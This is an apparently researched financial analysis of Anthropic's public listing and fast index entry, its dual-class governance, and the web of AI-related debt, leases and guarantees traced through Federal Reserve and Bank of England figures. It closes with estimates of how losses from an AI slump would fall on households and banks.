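The sums are small for an individual saver. Liverance's hypothetical retiree has $1.2 million, split between an S&P 500 fund, a total-market fund and a Nasdaq-100 fund. Under the original terms, $985 of that would go into Anthropic, and at the 3 December price about $1,800 would. The retiree already owned about $2,500 of Anthropic indirectly, through shares in Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. If Anthropic's shares halved, the direct loss would be about $900, less than the account might gain or lose on an ordinary day. A general fall in AI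 shares would cause a much larger loss, because AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500. Roughly $350,000 of the $700,000 that the retiree holds in the S&P 500 fund already depends on them.

After their first purchase, index funds will have to buy more Anthropic shares as lock-ups end and more shares become tradable, because the company's weight in the index will rise. On 3 December the company was worth almost as much as Meta, at $1.63 trillion, so if the index eventually counts all of its shares, it will weigh about as much as Meta does.

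### How a small float moves prices

Most investors buy less of a share as its price rises, but an index fund buys its allotted amount at any price because it has to match the index. If index funds buy part of a small float, the price has to rise until the remaining investors are willing to hold fewer shares.

A share price can move without anyone changing their opinion of the company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 shares are tradable and that ordinary investors want to hold 150 shares minus one for every dollar of the price. At $50 they want exactly 100. If index funds then buy 15 shares regardless of price, 85 are left for ordinary investors, and the price rises to $65. Later a lock-up ends and insiders sell 30 more shares. If the index funds buy none of them, ordinary investors must hold 115, and the price falls to $35.

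The order of events in this example is realistic, but both price moves would be smaller in practice because real investors respond more to price than the ones in the example do. Real index funds would also buy some of the insiders' shares, which would soften the fall.

A small float alone does not cause the squeeze, because most indices weight a company by its float, so funds need fewer shares when fewer are available to trade. The Nasdaq-100 appears to work differently. In Liverance's example, Anthropic's weight in the Nasdaq-100 fund is almost six times its weight in the total-market fund. Under plain float weighting it would be only about twice as large, because the whole US market is worth about twice as much as the Nasdaq-100. The most likely explanation is that Nasdaq counts a company with a small float at about three times that float. If so, Nasdaq-100 funds must buy about three times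 as many of the tradable shares as they would under plain float weighting.

Other traders can weaken the effect by acting early. The dates of index entry are public, so hedge funds buy beforehand and sell to the index funds on the day. Shares joining the S&P 500 used to jump in price, but that jump has largely faded since the 1990s. But most of those companies had large floats and long trading histories, so the same may not hold for Anthropic.

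Anthropic's share price does not clearly show the effect of joining an index. Parekh attributes an 8% rise on 3 December to news of its Nasdaq-100 entry, but Nasdaq confirmed the entry late that day, and Business Standard had published the likely date more than two weeks earlier. The shares had also been rising for several days after falling in a wider retreat from AI stocks.

Ordinary index funds don't have to sell a share when its price falls, unlike leveraged funds, which must sell after every drop. If a share loses half its value, its weight in the index falls too, so the fund's holding still matches the index. Index funds sell only when their own investors withdraw money, which people saving for retirement seldom do all at once. But index funds also don't buy a share because it has become cheap, so the more of the float they own, the fewer investors are left to buy when others sell.

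If index funds ended up with, for example, 29% of the shares Anthropic sold, everyone else would hold about 700 million. The 303 million shares that come out of lock-up on 15 December would equal more than two-fifths of that amount.

The ECB's November 2026 review includes a special feature titled *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026). An earlier ECB study (2024) describes two ways in which passive investing may make markets more fragile. Shares may move together more, because funds buy and sell the whole index at once, and the market may become more concentrated, which exposes investors to trouble at its largest companies.

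Neither effect amounts to systemic risk as long as the funds have not borrowed. A pension saver who loses money on Anthropic is poorer, but no lender can demand immediate repayment. Hedge funds that borrow to buy ahead of the index funds are more dangerous because they have to sell if the trade goes wrong.

### The dispute over fast entry

On 7 December, elected financial officials from five states asked Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell indices, to delay Anthropic's entry into their indices. *US state officials ask Nasdaq to delay Anthropic's index entry* (Stan, 2026) lists the signatories as the treasurers of Massachusetts, New Mexico, Illinois and Washington and the comptroller of Maryland, all of whom oversee public retirement funds. New York City's comptroller joined the letter to FTSE Russell. The officials argued that fast entry can force funds to buy "highly volatile,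 insufficiently seasoned securities" before the market has absorbed a company's results and the supply of insiders' shares. They also objected to Anthropic's heavy spending commitments and how much power its co-founders keep.

Their strongest point is about insiders' shares. For Anthropic, the Nasdaq-100 purchase is due six days after the first large lock-up ends, so employees and early investors who want to sell can expect index funds to buy many shares whatever the price. Exchanges also have a conflict of interest, since they earn fees from listings and can offer early index entry to attract them. As Stan notes, Anthropic chose Nasdaq partly because only companies listed there can join the Nasdaq-100.

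The officials use SpaceX as a cautionary example, though the loss has been small so far. By Liverance's calculation, $10,000 of its shares bought on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100 was worth $9,573 about four months later. Liverance also found that, of the four earlier giant IPOs that had been trading for at least a year, three were below their offer price at the one-year mark. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a fund loses little by waiting to buy.

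Nasdaq and the owner of FTSE Russell declined to comment to Reuters on the letters. The usual argument for fast entry is that an index should represent its market. An index of the largest companies on Nasdaq is incomplete without one worth $1.5 trillion, and a saver who buys a total-market fund expects it to cover the whole market. Leaving out a giant company is also a bet that its shares will do worse than the rest, and investors choose index funds to avoid that kind of judgement.

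Waiting can cost savers money too. Tesla did not join the S&P 500 until December 2020, ten years after it listed, largely because it had not met the profit rule. Its shares rose by about 70% in the five weeks between the announcement and its entry, and index funds had to pay the higher price. Waiting to add Facebook saved index funds money. The company listed at $38 in May 2012, fell below $18 as lock-ups ended, and was at about $28 when it joined the Nasdaq-100 that December.

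The fast rules happened to work well in Anthropic's first weeks of trading. Total-market funds that bought at the close of the fifth trading day, 25 November, paid less than $83 a share, which was less than IPO investors paid and much less than Nasdaq-100 funds would have paid on 3 December.

A compromise would be to admit very large companies quickly but count only their float, the shares actually available to trade. Savers would own the new company in proportion to those shares, and the purchases would grow only as insiders' shares reached the market. On the figures above, this would cut the Nasdaq-100 purchase by about two-thirds. The short delay officials requested would do less, because it would postpone the forced purchase without reducing it.

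### What shareholders can decide and what they can learn

A pension fund that owns shares can normally vote on who runs the company, but Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no such power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share, of which the public can buy only Class A. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A shareholders' votes will generally make no difference to the result.

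A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which never expires and lets the trust elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Neither share pays its holder anything. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold mostly Class N shares, which have no votes.

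In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company and could overrule the trust if employees sided with them. On his reading, the trust becomes decisive only after enough founders have left. The trust may therefore not make the final decisions in a crisis, even though it has the formal power to choose most directors.

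Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Shareholders therefore cannot insist that profit come first. Delaware law does let holders of at least $2 million of a listed company's shares sue if they think the directors have failed to strike a balance. Any large pension fund would qualify, but a court is unlikely to second-guess a decision the directors made in good faith. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for this reason.

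Founder control is common among technology companies and has not obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures do not show that weak voting rights raise returns, since strong founders may well demand control because investors are keen enough to grant it.

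An ordinary shareholder who dislikes how a company is run can vote against the directors or sell. Nasdaq-100 index funds can vote their Anthropic shares but cannot change the result, and they must hold the shares for as long as the company is in the index. Only investors who can sell are able to discipline the company through its share price, and that pressure might also discourage it from slowing its work for safety reasons.

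The main public benefit of a listing is disclosure. Before the filing, outsiders relied on leaks and whatever a laboratory chose to announce. A listed company must publish audited accounts every year and results every quarter, and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about its risks. A daily share price, though imperfect, also gives lenders and suppliers an early sign of trouble, whereas a private laboratory's official value can stay unchanged for months after investors have lost confidence in it.

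Some of Anthropic's disclosures bear directly on systemic risk. Liverance reported that the company told investors in its amended filing that its AI was doing enough research to roughly double the pace at which its models improve. This crossed a threshold in the company's safety rules, which then required more safeguards but not a halt. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the previous quarter, but the company still made a net loss. Accounting can exaggerate such losses. Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion of the first-half loss to a rise in Anthropic's own value, which forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares. He puts its cash flow for the same period at positive $3.9 billion.

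The filing also indicates how much other companies depend on Anthropic's growth. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion of cash and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Those commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can pay for them only if its sales keep growing or investors and lenders keep providing money.

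## Tracing AI debt, leases and guarantees

Other companies borrow on the strength of commitments like Anthropic's $800 billion for computing. Expecting Anthropic's payments, a cloud provider orders chips and leases data centres, and the owner of each data centre uses the lease to get a loan. To trace AI debt, an analyst follows these commitments from company to company until reaching the lenders, and works out at each step who has to pay if someone else doesn't.

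### Why the companies began to borrow

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses, but by 2025 that was becoming difficult. Amazon's operations brought in about $140 billion in cash that year, and it had about $11 billion left after paying for buildings and equipment. In February 2026 it announced plans to invest about $200 billion that year. Bonds were an obvious way to fill the gap, because investors wanted little extra interest for lending to companies instead of governments. That premium was still below its long-run median in November 2026, according to 樊.

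Data-centre developers and AI laboratories needed outside money from the start because they had too little cash of their own. Lenders often wanted a financially stronger company to rent the site or cover part of any loss, which is why so much AI debt has a lease or a guarantee attached.

AI financing changed quickly. In November 2025 Philip Jefferson, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said that AI firms "may be increasing their use of debt", Treasury Today reported. He added that if analysts' forecasts of much more borrowing came true, losses could grow too. A year later, according to 樊's summary, Federal Reserve staff described a mixture of public bonds, private loans, structured credit and project finance, on top of fast-growing leases and guarantees.

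### The instruments, from corporate bonds to loans on chips

A corporate bond is the simplest of these arrangements. The company borrows in its own name, and bondholders have a claim on everything it earns. If one of Alphabet's data centres stood empty, Alphabet would still have to pay its bondholders out of its advertising revenue. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. The industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank thinks this borrowing may be pushing up interest rates worldwide.

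Some of the bonds are in euros, including €6.75 billion that Alphabet sold in spring 2025 and another €6.5 billion that November. Bond indices usually weight companies by how much debt they have outstanding, so a European fund that tracks one has to lend more to a technology company as that company borrows more. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026) covers AI borrowing in general, and *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026) covers investors in the euro bonds. The ECB published both analyses with its November review. It also warned that AI companies' financing is opaque because they own stakes in one another and have promised to buy from and lend to one another.

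Private credit suits borrowers that are too small or too risky for the bond market, or that need money too quickly to use it. A fund negotiates the loan directly and normally keeps it, so there is no daily price to show that lenders are getting worried. The funds were under some pressure by November 2026. 樊 reported that business development companies, which are US funds that lend mostly to smaller firms, had fallen in price, and that funds were still limiting withdrawals while more money left than came in. Withdrawals leave a fund with less to lend, which is a problem for a developer whose loan is about to expire. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) adds that lower-rated AI borrowers were already paying a higher premium.

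A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. Its lenders can claim the project's rent and assets, but normally not the other assets of the sponsor, the company behind the project. Under US accounting rules, the sponsor must include the vehicle's debt in its own accounts if it both controls the decisions that matter most to the vehicle and would bear a significant share of the gains or losses. Sponsors therefore often leave an outside investor with the majority stake and most of the control.

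In a securitisation, a developer pools loans or leases on several data centres and sells investors claims on the income, in slices. Suppose the pool is worth $1 billion, and investors buy $700 million of senior notes, $200 million of middle-ranking notes and $100 million of junior notes. If the pool loses $150 million, the junior investors lose everything, the middle group loses a quarter of its money, and the senior investors lose nothing. Vantage Data Centers completed the first deal of this kind in 2018, for about $1.1 billion. The slices protect senior investors best when the loans are unlikely to fail together. Unlike a pool of mortgages, which may depend on thousands of households, a pool of data centres may depend on four or five tenants in the same industry.

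Lenders also accept chips as security. In August 2023 CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, borrowed $2.3 billion from lenders led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, and pledged its Nvidia chips. Chips wear out and go out of date much faster than buildings, so the loan has to be repaid quickly. For example, a lender might lend $700 million against $1 billion of chips, with the borrower repaying $140 million a year. If the chips lose 30% of their remaining value each year, they still cover the loan: they are worth $700 million after one year, when the borrower owes $560 million, and $490 million after two, when it owes $420 million. If they lose 45% a year, they are worth slightly less than the loan after one year and $117.5 million less after two.

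Nobody knows which rate to assume. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of renting its machines with Nvidia's H100 chip by up to 44%. Seven months later, with computing scarce, it raised the price of reserving machines with the slightly newer H200 by about 15%. A borrower is most likely to default when computing is plentiful and cheap, which is also when the chips sell for the least, so lenders rely mainly on the borrower's contracts with its customers. Chip designers may also guarantee that the chips will keep a minimum value. In their November report, Federal Reserve staff described this practice as frequent.

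A lease lets a developer borrow on the strength of a large company's credit without that company taking out a loan. A hyperscaler promises to pay rent, often for ten years or longer, and the developer borrows against that promise. US accounting rules put a lease on the tenant's balance sheet when the tenant gets access to the site, not when it signs. A signed lease on a data centre that will open in 2028 therefore does not appear as a liability in 2026, although the tenant can't easily get out of it.

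A residual value guarantee is a promise to pay the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount at a future date. Other guarantees cover a tenant's rent. In August 2025 Google guaranteed up to $3.2 billion of the rent that Fluidstack, a small cloud company, had agreed to pay TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that was building data centres. In return, Google received rights to about 14% of TeraWulf's shares. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Federal Reserve points out that such stakes tie large companies even more closely to smaller, weaker borrowers.

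### One vehicle, from opening to failure

Suppose a special-purpose vehicle builds a data centre for $8 billion. Investors put in $1 billion, the vehicle borrows the other $7 billion, and a technology company rents the site. The tenant also guarantees up to $2 billion of the site's residual value. Several years later the tenant leaves. The vehicle has repaid $1 billion of its debt and owes $6 billion, but the building and equipment sell for only $3.5 billion. The investors lose their $1 billion, and the lenders are $2.5 billion short. The former tenant pays $2 billion under its guarantee, and the lenders lose the remaining $0.5 billion.

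The rule is that the guarantor pays the smaller of the shortfall and its cap, and lenders lose whatever remains. The result depends heavily on the sale price:

| Assets fetch | Shortfall on $6 billion of debt | Guarantor pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
| $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

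In the middle case, the guarantee reduces the lenders' loss from 42% of what they are owed to about 8%. The table assumes that the guarantor can pay. If it is bankrupt too, the lenders lose the full shortfall.

Before the failure, the guarantor's balance sheet shows very little of this exposure. Accountants record a guarantee at roughly what it would cost to get someone else to take it on, which might be $50 million or $100 million if they think it is unlikely to be called. An analyst has to look in the notes to the accounts to find the $2 billion maximum.

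Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-known real deal of this kind. In October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta kept 20%. A vehicle on Blue Owl's side sold about $27 billion of bonds maturing in 2049, most of them to the bond manager Pimco. Meta agreed to rent the whole campus, but only for four years at first, with options to extend. It also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves in that time and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta must make a payment, up to a cap.

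The guarantee makes the bonds safe enough to sell, because bondholders are lending for more than two decades to a project whose only tenant has committed to four years. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself. They pay 6.58% interest, roughly a percentage point more than Meta paid on its own long-term bonds later the same month. On $27 billion, the extra interest comes to about $270 million a year, which Meta in effect pays through its rent. In exchange, Meta gets the right to leave early and keeps the bonds out of its reported debt.

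Nvidia has given a larger guarantee, with a different trigger, of up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio that belongs to the developer SB Energy. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that Nvidia pays if a tenant becomes insolvent or misses a payment and fails to make it up. The guarantee takes effect in stages, as each lease begins, and declines over 20 years. The maximum is close to the $120 billion Nvidia earned in its last full financial year, but the staging makes it very unlikely that Nvidia would owe all of it at once.

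A dollar of Nvidia's guarantee is probably worth less to a lender than a dollar of Meta's, even though Nvidia is more profitable today. In an AI slump, Nvidia would face claims from landlords just as its chip sales were falling. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which might hold up well.

### What the Federal Reserve counted in November 2026

The Federal Reserve's November report was the first to give the data-centre build-out its own section, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, points out. Its main figures measure different things:

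| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than $680 billion | Debt related to advanced computing that borrowers issued in 2026, up to October; the figure for all of 2023 was $130 billion | Some private placements |
| About 31% | Advanced computing's share of the debt that investment-grade companies outside finance issued in 2026; it was below 6% in 2023 | Banks and lower-rated companies |
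| More than $1.1 trillion | Public debt related to advanced computing that was outstanding in October 2026 | Private credit |
| More than $1 trillion | Leases that seven companies had signed but that had not begun by mid-2026 | Leases already in force |
| More than $2 trillion | The same companies' guarantees and purchase commitments | Any discount for late or unlikely payment |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Many of the purchase commitments are take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity, used or not.

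EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains which debt the $680 billion figure covers. Federal Reserve staff counted public deals and securities sold under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade bonds that the issuer hasn't registered for sale to the public. They left out placements under Section 4(a)(2), in which a company sells debt privately to a few investors, so $680 billion is a minimum. The comparison with 2023 also understates the growth, because it compares ten months of 2026 with all of 2023. At the same monthly pace, borrowers would issue about $816 billion in 2026, more than six times the 2023 total.

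Other estimates for 2026 are much lower. EconoTimes gives $228 billion to $296 billion for the bonds of five large technology companies, and about $368 billion for all investment-grade AI bonds. Estimates that also include riskier borrowers range from $570 billion to $680 billion. Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* reported in June that the bank expected more than $570 billion worldwide for the full year. These estimates are largely consistent, since they cover different groups of borrowers.

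The Federal Reserve found that advanced computing made up 31% of investment-grade borrowing, and the Bank of England put hyperscalers at about 8%. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. The Bank counts only hyperscalers' bonds and divides them by a larger total. If the $305 billion of hyperscalers' bonds is 8%, that total is about $3.8 trillion, which is investment-grade issuance worldwide. The Federal Reserve's total leaves out financial companies, and would be no more than $2.2 trillion even if all $680 billion of AI debt were investment-grade.

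The most quoted figure, $3 trillion, is the sum of the last two rows of the table and covers commitments that the companies do not record as debt. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, called it a "potential maximum nominal value" in a speech that Lichtenberg reported. It is a maximum because it includes guarantees in full, although most may never cost anything. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found that guarantees for other companies make up about 4% of it, or roughly $120 billion. Most of the $3 trillion consists of the companies' own leases and orders, which they will have to pay for in any event.

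The figure is nominal because Federal Reserve staff did not discount it, so they counted a dollar due in 2040 the same as one due tomorrow. If a company owes $1 trillion of rent in equal instalments over 15 years, those payments are worth about $690 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. Debt on a balance sheet is closer to this discounted value, which is one reason the staff warned readers not to compare it directly with the nominal figure.

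The Bank of England's total of just over $4 trillion differs from the others because it includes debt already issued as well as leases, orders, guarantees and standby commitments. These are obligations, and none of them is a loss yet. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, lists the six companies covered: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Five of them are also among the Federal Reserve's seven, but the Bank leaves out Nvidia and Broadcom.

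A smaller discrepancy concerns the seven companies' recorded debt. EconoTimes reported that it had passed $800 billion by mid-2026, while Barr expected it to pass that level before the end of the year. Barr's version is safer to use because it comes from the institution that counted the debt.

### How circular financing counts the same demand twice

Nvidia and CoreWeave are a well-documented case of circular financing. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, owns some of its shares and has agreed to rent any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers. CoreWeave disclosed the rental agreement in September 2025. It runs until April 2032, and the order has an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia bought a further $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026.

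In a hypothetical example, a cloud company buys $5 billion of chips and rents them out for $2 billion a year. Outside customers pay $1.2 billion, and the chip designer pays $0.8 billion because it promised to rent any capacity left over. The chip designer reports strong sales, and the cloud company reports that its machines are fully rented. Both reports reflect the same demand, because the cloud company bought the chips expecting to rent them out, and only 60% of that demand comes from outside customers. An analyst who treated the reports as two separate signs that customers want more computing would overstate demand.

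The same demand can also be counted several times even when no supplier funds its customer. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and, according to press accounts, used much of the capacity to serve OpenAI. When OpenAI pays Microsoft, Microsoft pays CoreWeave and CoreWeave pays Nvidia, all three suppliers record sales, although only one laboratory wanted the computing. This is normal in any supply chain, just as a baker's sales include the price of the flour. But adding the suppliers' sales or order books together overstates demand for AI. To avoid this, analysts can count only what people and businesses outside the chain pay for AI services, then compare that with the cost of the whole chain.

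Suppliers have long financed their customers, as aircraft and car makers routinely do. This is often sensible, because the supplier usually knows better than a bank what the product will be worth second-hand. But during the telecoms boom, the equipment maker Lucent committed about $8 billion to finance its customers, many of them young companies that soon failed. Lucent lost future sales and the money it had lent at the same time. Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was and could absorb much larger losses, but it too risks losing sales and the money it has committed to customers together. The Bank of England thinks the financing of AI is becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

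### Whether hyperscalers' cash can carry the burden

The argument for calm is that the largest companies make a lot of money. If the seven companies' debt reaches $800 billion at an interest rate of 5%, they will pay about $40 billion a year in interest. Alphabet alone generated about four times that in cash from its operations in 2025. By this measure, the companies could borrow a good deal more without difficulty, and one or two empty data centres would pose little risk to their bondholders.

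Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together generated about $420 billion of operating cash in 2025. In January and February 2026 they announced plans to invest roughly $505 billion during the year, based on the midpoint of each company's range. If their operating cash grew by 20% in 2026, it would just about cover these plans, leaving nothing for dividends, share buybacks or stakes in laboratories. Cash therefore pays for most of the build-out at these three companies, but no longer all of it. The Bank of England expects AI businesses to need even more outside finance in 2027.

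When demand is lower than expected, a company can usually stop building, and its cash then recovers within a few quarters. Meta did this on a small scale in late 2022, when it cut its investment plans for the next year after its share price collapsed. Leases and take-or-pay contracts weaken this protection. A hyperscaler can drop plans for a data centre it has not ordered yet, but it must still pay for one it has agreed to rent until 2040. The $3 trillion is more useful as a measure of this lost flexibility than as a measure of debt. If the seven companies paid it evenly over ten years, they would together pay $300 billion a year, much of it for chips and buildings already in their investment plans.

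Averages also hide the weaker companies. Oracle generated about $21 billion of operating cash in the year to May 2025 and planned to invest about $50 billion in the following year. In February 2026 it said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion from bonds and shares during the calendar year. Oracle's creditors have no claim on Alphabet's advertising revenue. Similarly, a hyperscaler's cash protects lenders to developers and small cloud companies only if a lease or guarantee obliges the hyperscaler to pay, and only up to the amount in the contract.

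So the defence holds for the bonds of the richest hyperscalers but is weaker for debt they back less directly. A lender to a developer with a 15-year lease to Microsoft is nearly as safe as Microsoft's own bondholders, at least once the building is finished. A lender whose collateral is chips rented to a loss-making laboratory depends on that laboratory's next funding round. According to Lichtenberg, the riskier slices of developers' debt belong mostly to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders, while the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure across the chain, from hyperscalers to utilities.

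### Counting errors

Published totals for AI debt go wrong in a few recurring ways, and most of them make the total too large.

- Adding a commitment to the debt it secures. Suppose a developer borrows $6 billion against a hyperscaler's promise to pay $9 billion of rent. The rent repays the loan, so the two do not add up to $15 billion of obligations. The hyperscaler owes $9 billion, and lenders can lose at most $6 billion plus interest.
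- Adding promises along a chain. Anthropic has promised to pay its cloud providers, and they have promised to pay chip designers and developers, partly out of Anthropic's money. Adding Anthropic's $800 billion to the hyperscalers' $4 trillion counts some of the same computing twice.
- Counting a lease twice when it begins. On that day it moves from the notes to the balance sheet. An analyst who takes the "not yet begun" figure from June and the lease liabilities from December will include some leases in both.
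- Adding what companies borrowed this year to what they owe. Most of the $680 billion that borrowers issued in 2026 is already in the $1.1 trillion outstanding. Some new bonds also replace old ones, so issuance overstates the growth in debt.
- Assigning the whole of a bond to AI. Alphabet and Amazon borrow for general purposes, and nobody outside can say which dollar bought a chip and which one bought back shares.
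- Treating missing data as missing debt. This error makes the total too small. Private loans do not appear in the public figure, and they may include the riskiest borrowers.

A ledger with one row per contract prevents most of these mistakes. Each row records who owes money to whom, the maximum amount, when it falls due, and which other debt it helps repay. For the vehicle that failed, the ledger would have rows for the $6 billion loan, the rent and the $2 billion guarantee. The last column would show that the rent and the guarantee are there to repay the loan, so the lenders' exposure is $6 billion, no matter how many other companies mention the same site in their accounts.

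## Working out who loses if AI disappoints and who loses if it succeeds

A ledger of debts shows who owes money, but who will fail to pay depends on what happens to AI. An analyst should consider at least two cases. In the first, AI earns much less than investors expect, and the companies that built it struggle to pay their debts. In the second, AI works so well that the companies and workers it replaces struggle to pay theirs. Some lenders lose money in both cases.

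### Who loses first if AI disappoints

If competition pushed the price of AI services so low that the laboratories' revenue stopped growing, orders for computing and chips would fall. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB considers cheaper models one of the main threats to current earnings expectations.

Shareholders would lose first, because share prices react to bad news within hours. A lender loses money only when a borrower misses a payment or cannot replace an expiring loan, which may be a year or two later. Circular financing could shorten the delay. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 circular deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for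 $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Trouble at a company at the centre of such a deal would immediately lower its backers' expected revenue, and therefore the value of the debt.

Households own shares directly and through retirement accounts. In the United States the richest tenth of households own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so most household losses would fall on people who can bear them. Savers in a defined-contribution pension scheme would see their balances fall at once, whereas a defined-benefit scheme would still owe the promised pensions, and the employer would have to make up any deficit, usually over many years. Insurers would share some losses with customers, since payouts on many life policies depend on how the investments perform.

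Private lenders would lose on loans to developers and small cloud companies. Their investors might not find out for some time, because the funds value loans with models instead of market prices. In the speech Lichtenberg reported, Federal Reserve governor Barr warned that opacity can deepen a sell-off, "as it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who can't tell which fund lent to a failed developer has a reason to withdraw money from all of them.

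### How much less households would spend

People who lose money on shares usually spend a little less. In a 2021 study, the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek compared parts of the United States where residents owned many shares with parts where they owned few. When the stock market rose, employment and pay in local businesses such as shops and restaurants grew faster in the first group. From the size of the difference, they estimated that households spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. If the effect is the same when prices fall, a $10 trillion loss would reduce spending by

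$10 trillion × 0.032 = $320 billion a year.

A common rule of thumb of 2 to 4 cents gives $200 billion to $400 billion, or roughly 1% to 2% of annual US household spending.

How far spending falls depends on who loses the money. Using Swedish records, Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi found in 2020 that the wealthiest 30% of households spent about 3 cents of each extra dollar of capital gains, while the poorer half spent 23 cents. But the poorer half of US households own only about 1% of the shares, so they would lose about $100 billion of the $10 trillion and cut their spending by $23 billion. At 3 cents per dollar, everyone else would cut theirs by about $297 billion, again making a total of $320 billion. The estimate would be too low if AI listings drew many poorer savers into the market.

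A larger fall would do proportionally more damage. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, until recently the IMF's second-ranking official, estimated that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost US households more than $20 trillion and investors elsewhere more than $15 trillion. It would lower US consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points, which is also about 3.5 cents less spending for each dollar households lost.

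These estimates leave out the investment that companies would cancel and the spending that people would cut if they lost their jobs. Respondents to the Federal Reserve's autumn 2025 survey thought that large enough market losses could weaken the labour market further and tighten financial conditions (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A $320 billion cut in spending might cause a recession, but it would affect the financial system only if enough people and companies then missed their loan payments.

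### What the banks' $1 trillion includes

The Federal Reserve puts the AI-related exposure of the largest US bank holding companies at "close to $1 trillion". That total covers five kinds of borrower, which would repay their loans from very different sources of income.

| Borrower | What the bank relies on for repayment |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | Cash from the whole business, including advertising and software |
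| Data-centre developers | Rent from tenants |
| Special-purpose vehicles | The rent and assets of one project |
| Private credit vehicles | Repayments from the companies the fund has lent to |
| Utilities | Customers' electricity bills |

A loan to Microsoft and a loan to a new developer count equally in this total, although the developer is far more likely to default. The total measures how much the banks have at stake, and a forecast of their losses would be much smaller.

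The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an earlier, more detailed count of direct lending, covering business loans by US banks with at least $100 billion of assets. In late 2025 these banks had promised about $450 billion to software, energy and semiconductor companies, which had drawn about $150 billion of it. For the average bank in this group, the drawn loans equalled 9% of tier 1 capital, the core capital that absorbs losses, and the promised amount equalled about 25%. The count includes companies with little connection to AI, because Chicago Fed staff could identify borrowers only by industry. Unlike the $1 trillion figure, it excludes banks' loans to private credit funds.

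The gap between 9% and 25% matters because companies in trouble often draw on their credit lines before they default, so a bank may lose money it had not yet lent when the slump began. The Chicago Fed staff called 25% the most the average bank could lose on these loans. They considered such a loss highly unlikely because some borrowers would keep paying and banks would recover part of what the others owed.

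If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of the $1 trillion and the banks recovered half of that, the banks would lose $50 billion, a little less than JPMorgan Chase alone earns in a year. If borrowers defaulted on 30% and the banks recovered only a fifth of that, they would lose $240 billion.

The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test estimated how banks would fare if share prices halved and US unemployment reached 10%. The 22 banks tested would lose about $550 billion, and their combined capital ratio would fall from 13.4% to 11.6%, still more than twice the minimum of 4.5%. EconoTimes notes that the annual test also covers the big banks' AI exposures. The results are good evidence that an AI slump alone would not bankrupt the largest US banks. But the test measures whether banks survive, and a bank that survives may still stop lending to others.

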